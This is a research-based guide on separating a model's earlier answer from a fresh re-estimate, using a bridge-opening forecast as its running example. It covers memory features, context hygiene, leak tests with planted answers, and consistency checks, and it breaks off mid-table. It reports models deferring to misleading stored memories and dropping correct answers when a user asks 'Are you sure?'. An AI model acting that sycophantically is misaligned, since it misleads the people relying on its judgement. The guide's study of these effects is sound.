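*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) examined systems that store past conversations and retrieve parts of them. In one example, which is similar to the note about the bridge, a user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. The stored memory records what someone told the user, and the correct answer doesn't depend on it.

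In a preliminary test, the researchers asked three models factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest drop in accuracy, from 56.1% without the memory to 40.2% with it. The share of its answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

The main experiment had five tasks. Three tested whether a model could keep a memory from overriding facts, evidence or the limits of the current request. The other two tested whether it could pick out an up-to-date preference and use a valid one. The researchers combined two models with seven memory systems. On the factual task, every system made both models less accurate:

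| Model | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory systems | Followed the misleading answer without memory | Followed it with memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 26.0–36.0% | 27.4% | 44.5–64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 56.3–63.4% | 18.7% | 32.0–42.7% |

Both benchmarks deal mainly with memories of the user's beliefs and preferences, so they are indirect evidence about how a model treats a stored estimate of its own. A model may defer to a belief because the user holds it, but may not defer to a forecast that the user merely received. The factual task is the closest match, but its memories pointed to wrong answers, whereas an old estimate may be reasonable.

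#### Filters, corrections and warnings

Filtering memories by relevance is unlikely to help with a repeated question. A saved estimate for the bridge answers the same question the user is asking, so a relevance filter would probably keep it. When Pulipaka and colleagues had another model choose which memories to pass on, failures caused by unrelated memories fell from 50% to 31%, but deference to the user's beliefs hardly changed. A strict filter based on similarity in meaning cut that deference from 88% to 14%. It also removed nearly everything useful, raising the failure rate for helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

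Adding a corrected note may not work well either. In the task about changed preferences, one memory system gave Qwen3-8B both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, and the model answered only 24.1% of those correctly. With another system, accuracy was 53.1% when the model received only the new preference and 26.4% when it received both. If the same holds for estimates, deleting the note with the 70% estimate is safer than adding one with the 45% estimate.

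Xiang and colleagues also tried telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. This instruction raised the model's average accuracy across the tasks by 5.2 points when it could see the full dialogue, but lowered it by 1.2 to 5.5 points with three memory systems. The instruction helped when memories conflicted with evidence but made the model less likely to use valid preferences.

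Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory. But some of the largest drops, 22.0 to 46.3 points, came in the task where the model was supposed to use the memory. Those drops fit at least as well with a model abandoning good answers when a user expresses doubt.

### What a developer's request can bring back

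Developers have more control over the context, but a stored conversation can still bring an old answer back. OpenAI saves responses from its Responses interface for 30 days by default, and a developer can prevent this by setting the "store" option to false. Conversation objects, which hold a series of turns, have no 30-day limit. A saved response or conversation object affects a new request only if the program refers to it. With the older Chat Completions interface, developers have to manage the conversation history themselves, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*.

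Turning storage off doesn't ensure a fresh context, because the program may keep its own copy of the history and send it again. The developer should check the full request for old turns and for references to stored ones. When a program continues from an earlier response, the old instructions no longer apply, as OpenAI's *Compact a response* explains, but the old turns remain in the context. A developer who tests only whether the instructions are gone could therefore wrongly conclude that the context is clean.

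Retained reasoning is harder to inspect. OpenAI returns it in encrypted form by default and tells developers who manage the history themselves to send every item back. That is sensible for continuing a task, but a program requesting a re-estimate should leave out all earlier reasoning, since the developer can't search it for the old figure.

#### Why a prompt cache is harmless

Providers often save time by reusing computation when two requests begin with the same text. This reuse, called prompt caching, gives the model no extra information, so it is not a memory of the first conversation.

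In the usual design of a language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers the model computes for the opening of a prompt depend only on that opening. If two requests begin with the same ten pages about the bridge, the model would compute the same numbers for those pages both times, apart from possible rounding differences. The provider can store the numbers in a cache and skip the second computation. The reply of 70% came after those pages, so it did not affect the stored numbers. The reused part can contain the old answer only if the new request also contains it, and in that case the model would see it without a cache too.

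### Summaries and an agent's notes

When a chat grows too long for the context window, software can replace the older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may keep the 70%, perhaps without the reasons or reservations that came with it, so waiting for an old answer to drop out of a long chat is unreliable. If the product or program shows the summary, the user can check it for the estimate. If it doesn't, the safe course is to open a new chat and supply the original evidence, not a summary of the conversation.

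An agent can also leave the answer in files. It may write "current forecast: 70%" in its working notes, and a later session may read them before starting work. Google says that Gemini's agent saves text files and code on a remote computer, partly to make later chats easier, and that users can delete them in the task settings. Claude's ordinary chats share memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent product, when Cowork runs in the cloud, so an estimate from either can return in the other. Cowork sessions on the user's own computer don't use this memory, according to Anthropic, though they could presumably still read a notes file in a folder they can access.

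A fresh copy of the model that has tools may still find the old answer by opening a spreadsheet or searching a shared drive. The user therefore has to check both the first prompt and the log of files the model opened and results it received, searching for "70%" and for paraphrases such as "seven in ten". To keep the old answer out, the user can give the model a new folder that contains only the evidence, or turn off its tools if it doesn't need them.

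### The user's own wording

No privacy setting can remove an answer that the user types back in. A user who asks "Is it still about 70%?" repeats the old figure. One who asks "Could you check whether that was too optimistic?" leaves out the number but reveals that there was an earlier estimate and that they think it was too high. Users can avoid this by saving the original question and pasting it unchanged into the new chat.

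The user's choice of evidence can also depend on the first answer. A user who thought 70% was too high might attach a news report about delays that wasn't part of the original request. The new estimate may well be better informed, but if it is lower, the user can't tell whether the report lowered it or the model's judgement varied. To separate the two, the user can first repeat the question in a fresh context with the original documents, then ask it in another fresh context with the report added.

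## Obtaining a fresh estimate step by step

Opening a fresh context is easy. Most of the work is in preparing the request, because the earlier answer can still influence the new estimate through the user's wording or choice of evidence.

### Preparing the question and the evidence

Begin by writing down the question and the answer format, ideally before seeing any answer at all. A user who has already read "70%" may word the question differently, for example by asking whether delays are likely. For the bridge, the request could read:

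> Estimate the probability that the bridge opens to all traffic on or before June 30, 2027. Use the documents below. Answer with one whole number from 0 to 100.

The date and the words "all traffic" define the event, so two answers can't differ just because the model interpreted "on schedule" differently each time. The fixed format saves the user from interpreting a reply such as "fairly likely", which someone who remembers the 70% might read as roughly 70%.

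The question should also be open-ended and leave out the old figure. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) compared open and yes/no questions in a method where a model checks the claims in its own draft. When the model answered each check separately, 22% of the items on its final lists were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. That gap is small for a test of 55 questions, but the researchers also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true.

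The next step is to sort the material from the old chat into evidence and verdicts. Evidence is anything that would be the same whatever the model had answered, such as a document or a measurement. A verdict is the estimate itself, the model's reasoning for it, or anyone's reaction to it.

| In the old chat | In the fresh request |
|---|---|
| The engineer's progress report | Include all of it |
| The user's remark that two piers failed inspection | Include it, with its date and source |
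| The model's list of the main risks | Leave it out and include the documents behind it |
| A news page that the model found in a search | Include it, along with the other relevant results |
| The model's calculation of monthly progress | Include the figures and let the model repeat the calculation |
| The estimate of 70% | Leave it out |
| The user's reply that 70% seems optimistic | Leave it out |

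Some sentences mix facts with judgments. If one reads "Work is badly behind, with only 61% of the deck in place", the request should include just the fact that 61% of the deck is in place.

### Making the calls

Then open a fresh context, with any memory feature off. If the model has tools, they should reach only the evidence.

The new prompt should contain the same documents in the same order as before, with no hint that this is a second attempt. Words such as "again" and "double-check" are hints, as is a filename like "forecast_v2". Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a hint of this kind on its own. For one creative-writing text, which they picked because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and to 4.36 when it also gave an attempt number and a low prior score. The hint made hardly any difference in their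 compliance data, where GPT-4.1 corrected 23.0% of the old errors with it and 21.6% without it. The hint may often be harmless, but leaving it out has no downside.

Repeating a prompt word for word shows how much a model's answers to it vary. Writing several versions in advance and using each equally often gives an estimate that doesn't depend on one phrasing. If the question offers options, their order can also affect the answer. Christian and Mazor presented each of their 60 disputes in both orders and averaged the results.

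It helps to save the full text of every request, the settings, and the model version that the provider reports. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes what can go wrong otherwise. An audit of 900 sessions in which models looked for errors in code and documents revealed 14 failed calls that had been counted as reviews with no findings. Eight of them came from a single condition. Song also recorded which models the program requested but not which ones the providers ran, and an earlier version of the paper mislabelled which reviewers had seen the original instructions.

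Finally, the user should decide in advance how many calls to make and how to treat a failed or unreadable reply, and should compare the answers only after all have arrived. A user who reads them one at a time may stop as soon as one matches the old 70%, or repeat a call whose answer looks odd. Either choice lets the earlier answer influence the final estimate through the user, even though the model never saw it.

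### When the evidence is scattered through a long conversation

These steps are harder to follow when the user has supplied the evidence bit by bit over a long chat that also contains the estimate. The model can still see that estimate if the user takes the tempting shortcut of restating the facts in the same chat and asking again.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Task instructions were split into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The models often attempted a full answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Combining the same pieces in a single new prompt preserved 95.1% of the original performance.

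For two models, the researchers also added a final turn to the old chat that restated all the pieces:

| Model | Pieces spread over the chat | Restated at the end of the same chat | Combined in a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Restating the information in the old chat recovered only about half of what a new prompt recovered. A new prompt could help less with a re-estimate, because the early attempts in this experiment came from incomplete instructions and were often wrong, while an estimate that the model gave after seeing all the evidence may be quite reasonable. The models tested are also old by now. Still, the results support Laban and colleagues' advice to consolidate the information and start a new conversation.

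#### Resending the raw evidence

The most direct way to consolidate is to copy the documents and the user's factual statements into one new message. This preserves details and leaves little room for judgement about what matters. But the message may be long, and the user has to remove reactions such as "that seems high".

A developer could save effort by keeping the user's messages and replacing each of the model's replies with a placeholder. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using "[Response provided]" as the placeholder, and the quality of the next answer fell only modestly. Unlike a single new message, though, the placeholder reveals that the model has already answered, which is a drawback for a re-estimate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the replies with unrelated filler text, and GPT-5.2 once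 apologised for its earlier "garbage text".

Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. That may suit an ordinary conversation, but a one-sentence summary of the reply about the bridge would probably just be the 70% estimate.

If all the evidence came before the first estimate, the user can instead branch the chat just before the request for that estimate. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested branching in 30 scenarios with deliberately distracting material and reported a 2.5% improvement in response quality with 58.1% less context. A branch keeps everything the model wrote before that point, including any view it gave on the contractor, and Armstrong's experiments suggest that such views can shift the next answer. The user also has to add any evidence that arrived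 after the branching point.

#### Having someone blind restate it

When the raw material is too long or disorganised to resend, a colleague or a model in a fresh context can write a statement of the facts without having seen the estimate. If the writer will work from the transcript, the user first has to delete the model's replies and any reactions to them, since these could reveal the estimate. The user should ask for every fact that bears on either outcome, with its source, and for no overall assessment.

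The restatement will still omit things, but its writer never saw the earlier estimate, so that estimate can't influence what is left out. If the writer is a copy of the same model, the restatement may omit what that model generally overlooks, and the new estimate will then have the same gaps.

#### Letting the model redact its own history

The easiest method for the user is to ask the model in the old chat to write the clean version. It is also the riskiest, because the model can see its own estimate as it writes.

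Models sometimes leak information by mistake. Christian and Mazor told Qwen to disregard a person's race and gender, then let it write requests to a copy of itself. It still named the person's race in 7% to 8% of the requests and their gender in 10% to 16%. A program can search a summary for an earlier estimate, such as "70%", more easily than for every clue to someone's gender. But the choice of facts in a summary can also reveal the earlier answer, and a search for the number would not detect that.

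Suppose the documents contain ten equally important facts about the bridge. Five are favourable, and each multiplies the odds of an on-time opening by 1.5. The other five are unfavourable, and each divides the odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, all ten together leave the probability at 50%. A model that has answered 70% then writes a summary that is accurate and omits its estimate, but includes four of the favourable facts and only two of the unfavourable ones. A fresh copy that reads the summary and weighs the facts correctly arrives at odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 69%. The user mistakes this for independent confirmation of the first estimate.

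The order and emphasis of the facts could have a similar effect. Writing the summary before anyone asks for an estimate removes the problem. If the only summary was written later, the user can give it to some fresh copies of the model and the raw documents to others. A clear difference between the two groups' answers means the summary has changed the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was the reason.

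### Does separation make answers more accurate?

An independent answer isn't necessarily a more accurate one, and the evidence that separation improves accuracy is mixed.

#### Checking claims without the draft

In Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft's claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked where she was born, the model answers Chicago.

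The researchers varied what the model could see while it answered the checks. They used Llama 65B, which is far weaker than current models. The table shows the percentage of list items that were correct and, for biographies, a factual accuracy score out of 100:

| Method | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checks | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
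| Checks answered with the draft in view | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Checks answered together, without the draft | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Each check answered in its own context | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft improved every score by 3 to 7 points. On the Wikidata lists and the biographies, however, checking with the draft visible improved scores more than hiding the draft then did. Adding a step that explicitly compared each check with the draft raised the biography score from 63.7 to 71.4, also a bigger gain than hiding the draft produced. The two sets of lists contained only 56 and 55 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

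The method also removed some correct items. On the Wikidata lists, checking without the draft cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. This contrast overstates the benefit of separation, because recalling where a given politician was born is easier than listing politicians born in a given city.

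Answering each check in a separate context still leaves two weaknesses. The model writes the checks after seeing the draft, so they cover the claims the draft makes but not what it left out. The same model also answers the checks, so it can confirm its own mistakes, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

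#### Reviewing work in a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, first released in March 2026, asked whether a model finds more errors in its work when it reviews that work in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported errors that were real:

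| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with the work only | 28.6% |
| Original session, single review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review reliably beat only the second review in the original session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors (28.3% against 27.1%).

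The paper's first version claimed an advantage over all three alternatives based on only the first of the three runs. Song later found that in one run of the single review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Because nobody could confirm that these findings came from the model, Song excluded the run. Including it would have made all three advantages statistically significant.

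The comparison is also harder to interpret because the reviews in the original session were in Korean, like the work itself, while the fresh ones were in English. This could have helped the fresh reviews if the model reasons better in English, or hurt them because the scoring program compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors.

A more basic limitation for re-estimates is that Song's design removes only the conversation around an answer, so the fresh reviewer still saw the answer itself. An independent re-estimate requires removing the answer too.

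A fresh session also doesn't remove the model's own blind spots. In the follow-up study, Song found that two fresh reviews by the original model caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come more from that model's ability than from combining different models.

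#### The same error under another name

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error, such as "The answer is 3" after the question of what 1 + 1 is, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Fourteen open non-reasoning models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the correct answer when the error was in their own reply. Tsui doesn't attribute this gap to authorship alone, because the model also had to continue an existing reply in that case, whereas it started a new one when the error was in the user's message.

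The benefit was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui moved such errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Experiments with planted errors may therefore greatly overstate how many real mistakes a model would catch if its work were presented as someone else's. Adding only the word "Wait" after a planted error closed 89.3% of the gap, so it is also possible to prompt a correction without a new context.

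### Testing the procedure for leaks

A user who follows every step may still miss a saved note or stored conversation. A planted-answer test can reveal this. The user puts a false earlier answer where a real one might be, runs the procedure as usual, and compares the results with those from runs without a planted answer.

Suppose fresh answers about the bridge cluster around 60%. The tester could plant an estimate of 23%, which is far enough away to have a visible effect and unusual enough to find in a log. The planted answer should still be plausible, because a model may reject an obvious falsehood and the test could then miss a leak. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma usually rejected a planted wrong answer about whether a number was even.

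The planted answer should also look like the model's own, because Kumaran and colleagues found no significant effect when they attributed a visible answer to another model. A developer can put the 23% in an "assistant" message in the stored history. In a chat product, the tester can save a memory such as "The assistant estimated a 23% chance that the bridge opens on time" and delete it after the test.

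If the tester can see the full request, searching it for "23" and for paraphrases is the quickest check. Otherwise the answers have to reveal the leak. Three sets of calls are useful:

- **Nothing planted.** These calls show the model's usual answers.
- **Planted, with the procedure in place.** If the procedure works, these answers should match the usual ones.
- **Planted in plain view.** These answers should shift. If they don't, the test can't detect a leak on this question.

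The tester also needs to know how often the model would give the planted answer without seeing it. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance data, GPT-4.1 chose the planted wrong label 18.7% of the time when it could see the label and 11.4% of the time when it couldn't, so showing the label accounts for only the 7.3-point difference.

#### How many calls the test needs

The simplest analysis turns each answer into a yes or no, such as whether it is above 60%, and compares the share of yeses in two conditions. If the share is near 50%, the number of calls needed in each condition is approximately

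$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the shift the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no leak. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$ if it is real.

| Shift in the share of yeses | Calls per condition | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
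|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 14 points |
| 10 points | 392 | 7 points |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3.5 points |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many calls. A test with 98 calls per condition can detect a saved note's strong influence on the answer, but it will usually miss a 5-point shift. Even if the measured difference is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −14 to +14 points, so the tester can't rule out a leak.

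Comparing average estimates takes fewer calls than comparing the share of answers above the old median, because it uses the size of each number. If answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 5-point shift in the average takes about 63 calls per condition. The same shift would raise the share above the old median from 50% to about 69%, which would take about 107 calls to detect.

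Repeated calls about the bridge show only whether the answer leaks on that question. A memory feature that searches for relevant notes might insert the planted one for some questions and not for others. To draw a general conclusion, the tester should plant answers to many questions, compute the shift for each, and base the margin of error on the variation between questions. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise calculated the uncertainty for their judges from the variation between texts, not from the number of scores.

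### When to keep the earlier context

A fresh context is the wrong choice when the earlier reasoning is evidence. If the model spent an hour studying the bridge's construction schedule and found that two tasks can't overlap, a quick answer without that finding is more independent but probably worse. The same applies to test results or web pages that the model can no longer retrieve.

The user can often include such a finding in the fresh request without the estimate. For example, the request might say, "The deck can't go on until the cables are in place, according to page 14 of the schedule," which the new copy can check. If the reasoning can't be separated from its conclusion, as with a mathematical proof, it is better to give the model the whole argument and ask it to look for errors. The result is a review of the first answer, and the user shouldn't count it as a second estimate.

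Some requests make sense only with the earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues describe a user who asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." The model can't replace that reference without seeing the list. When the researchers deleted the entire history from their conversations, answer quality dropped substantially, although 36.4% of the users' later messages were self-contained.

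Starting a fresh context can also lose a valid correction, as happened in the experiments by Dutta and colleagues. If the user has told the model that the opening date moved from June to September, that fact belongs in the new request, even if the user first raised it as an objection to the 70% estimate.

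## Running consistency checks

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question in two fresh contexts and compare the answers. If they differ a lot, a single answer from that model isn't very reliable. Matching answers can still be wrong. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that a model's picture of the world could be coherent even if it placed every country at the North Pole and gave each an area of one square metre.

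Related questions make a harder test, because their answers have to fit together without being the same. A user could run these checks on the bridge:

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 70% and 55% |
| Negation | "Opens by June 30" and "does not open by June 30" add up to 100% | 70% and 40% |
| Deadline | "Opens by June 30" is no likelier than "opens by September 30" | 70% and 65% |
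| Condition | The chance that the deck is ready by March, times the chance of opening on time if it is, equals the chance of both | 80%, 75% and 70% (should be 60%) |

When answers break such a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, although the check can't show which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of test for cases where nobody knows the right answer, such as forecasts. The wording has to be exact. If one question says "opens to all traffic" and its negation says "does not open", a bridge open only to buses fits neither.

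### How much a visible answer inflates agreement

All these checks need fresh contexts, and a simple model of copying shows how badly a visible answer can distort even the easiest one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives answer $i$ in a fresh context. Two fresh answers then agree with probability $\sum p_i^2$. Now suppose the second answer copies the first with probability $c$ and is otherwise a fresh draw. The chance of agreement becomes

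$$A = c + (1 - c)\sum_i p_i^2$$

If the model answers "on time" 60% of the time and "late" 40% of the time, two fresh answers agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). With $c = 0.8$, agreement rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.52, or 90.4%. Fresh answers would agree that often only if the split were about 95/5, so a user who trusted the agreement rate would think the model was nearly certain when its answers are actually split 60/40.

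A shown/hidden comparison measures both agreement rates, and rearranging the formula gives $c$:

$$c = \frac{A_{\text{shown}} - A_{\text{hidden}}}{1 - A_{\text{hidden}}}$$

In the example, $c$ is (0.904 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.8. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o, when it received no advice, kept 99.3% of visible answers and 64.8% of hidden ones, so $c$ is about 0.98. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o literally copied its answers, since $c$ measures the size of the pull and not its cause.

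The estimate is useful only on questions where fresh answers vary. If fresh answers agree 98% of the time, a change of one percentage point in $A_{\text{shown}}$ changes $c$ by 0.5.

The copying model fails when seeing an earlier answer makes the language model less likely to repeat it, as happened when GPT-4o chose random digits. If fresh answers agree 52% of the time and answers within a chat agree 30% of the time, the formula gives $c = -0.46$, which can't be a probability. Averaging over questions can also hide the earlier answer's influence. Suppose a model always repeats its visible answer on half the questions and always switches on the other half. Overall agreement is 50%, almost the same as for fresh answers, so $c$ comes out near zero even though the second answer depended on the first for every question. The tester should therefore calculate $c$ for each question, or at least for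 each kind of question.

An earlier numerical estimate can influence the next one without the two matching. For example, an earlier 70% may pull the next answer from 50% to 60%. For numerical estimates, it is therefore better to repeat the whole two-answer procedure many times on one question and compute the correlation between first and second answers. This correlation equals $c$ under the copying model, but it also reflects partial influence. A negative correlation means that higher first answers tend to be followed by lower second answers.

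### Checks on forecasting models

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They asked the questions in parallel, so no answer could affect another, and took the median of several calls. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs, 12.5% of rewordings and 58.8% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule. The last figure isn't comparable with the others. A negation pair counted as a strong violation only if its two probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%, but the researchers took a square root when scoring Bayes' rule, so a gap of just over 4 points was enough.

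To check how many violations came from random variation alone, the researchers also asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times without rewording it. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks, again querying the model separately on each question. They measured every violation in one unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If $p$ is the stated chance that an event happens and $q$ the stated chance that it doesn't, the violation is

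$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This measure is zero when $p + q = 1$. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.010, and answers of 89% and 1% give about 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%, much as log-odds do. With the first pair's score as the threshold for failure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction markets.

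Forecasters with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate. Over all ten checks, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.62 on prediction-market questions and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The correlation reached 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities, but it was −0.36 for negation on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall relationship to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. These correlations compare forecasters, so they don't show that a model's consistent answers are its correct ones.

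#### Recent models

Language models still often give probabilities that contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the probabilities of 14 events defined by the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The last number should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A trader could profit whatever the stock did by betting on the two separate ranges and against the combined one, a set of bets called a Dutch book.

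The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by either measure gave a similar order (rank correlation 0.91).

GPT-OSS-120B also shows why repeating one question isn't enough. It gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, so it would have looked almost perfectly consistent on a repetition check, but its answers to related questions contradicted each other. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had coffee that morning, made the contradictions worse.

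Most models' answers vary more than that, and a tester has to allow for it. If each answer about the bridge has a standard deviation of 5 points, the sum of the answers for a claim and its negation has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a single total of 107% is little evidence of inconsistency. Averaging 25 fresh answers to each question reduces the standard deviation of the sum to about 1.4 points, and a total of 107% would then be a real contradiction.

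*Latent Coherence* (2026) makes a similar correction for seven frontier models, separating persistent incoherence from the noise caused by rewording a question. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, and three had persistent incoherence that varied from item to item. Within every model, large contradictions were a sign of inaccurate answers, so the check is useful for deciding which estimates to re-examine.

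### Asking related questions together or separately

Asking for the chance of an on-time opening and the chance of a late one in a single prompt saves time, but the model can then get the second number by subtracting the first from 100%. The two answers can therefore add up even if the model's separate estimates would not.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, the contradictions shrank to about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. But pairing events with a looser logical connection made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone. In Armstrong's experiments on coupling, one answer could likewise shift the next in either direction.

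Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared asking for related forecasts in separate chats with asking for them in one chat, using 30 sets of forecasts. With separate chats, more than half of the sets contained contradictions for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, contradictions appeared in 10% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in only one set for Gemma 4 31B. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because by the paper's definition any difference between the forecasts for two wordings of an event allows a Dutch book, and forecasts from separate calls often differ slightly by chance. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation that separate conversations share.

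Separate answers are more informative than joint ones for checking a model's judgement. Suppose that, in separate fresh contexts, a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge will open on time and a 50% chance that it will be late. The second answer implies only a 50% chance of opening on time, and this conflict is a warning not to rely on either answer. A joint answer of 70% and 30% would hide the conflict, and any error in the first number would carry over to the second.

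Asking related questions together can also improve results on one consistency check without improving them on others. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write the opposite of each question and answer both at once. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Separate questions can also show that a model can detect something its answer leaves out. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied models that judge factual claims and can answer that the evidence conflicts. The models sometimes chose one side even when the evidence did conflict. When asked in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side, compared with less than 12% of those on which choosing a side was correct.

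#### Reconciling the answers afterwards

People who have to act on a set of forecasts need them to be consistent with each other. They can collect and save separate answers first, then reconcile them without compromising the consistency check. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. For each question, they generated related ones, ran the forecaster on all of them, and trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts given the full set and the reasoning behind each. Consistency violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. The improvement was only 2.7% when the smaller model saw the forecasts without the reasoning.

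Making forecasts consistent is much easier than making them more accurate. A language model without this training removed every consistency violation, but its revised forecasts had a Brier score 4.0% worse than the originals.

### The same evidence, at once or in pieces

A consistency check can also keep the question fixed and vary how the evidence arrives. A model should give the same estimate whether it receives five facts about the bridge in one message or over five turns. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) used this test with the split-up tasks that Laban and colleagues had developed. Splitting the text did little harm by itself. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of mathematics problems from a complete prompt and 87.4% when the pieces came together in one message, but only 65.9% when they came over several turns with the model replying in between.

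The researchers blame premature answers, which Laban and colleagues had also observed. In self-anchored drift, as the researchers call it, the model keeps relying on its early assumptions after it receives the missing facts.

Comparing final answers shows only that the two presentations led to different results. To find where they diverge, the researchers fixed the opening words of an answer and compared the model's probabilities for the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

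$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ after the conversation, and $Q(v)$ is its probability after the complete prompt. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the conversation gives "12" a 60% chance and "15" a 40% chance, while the complete prompt gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.31. Replacing the model's early replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length lowered the divergence, which is good evidence that the content of those replies caused part of it.

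#### Training the drift away

The remedy trains one copy of the model to match a second, frozen copy. The frozen copy reads the complete prompt, which contains no extra facts but presents them more cleanly. The trained copy reads the conversation, including its own early replies, and writes a final answer. At each token of that answer, both copies compute probabilities for the next token, and training moves the trained copy's probabilities toward the frozen copy's.

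Lin, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 mathematics conversations. The table gives its scores before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, complete prompt | 90.2 | 90.2 |
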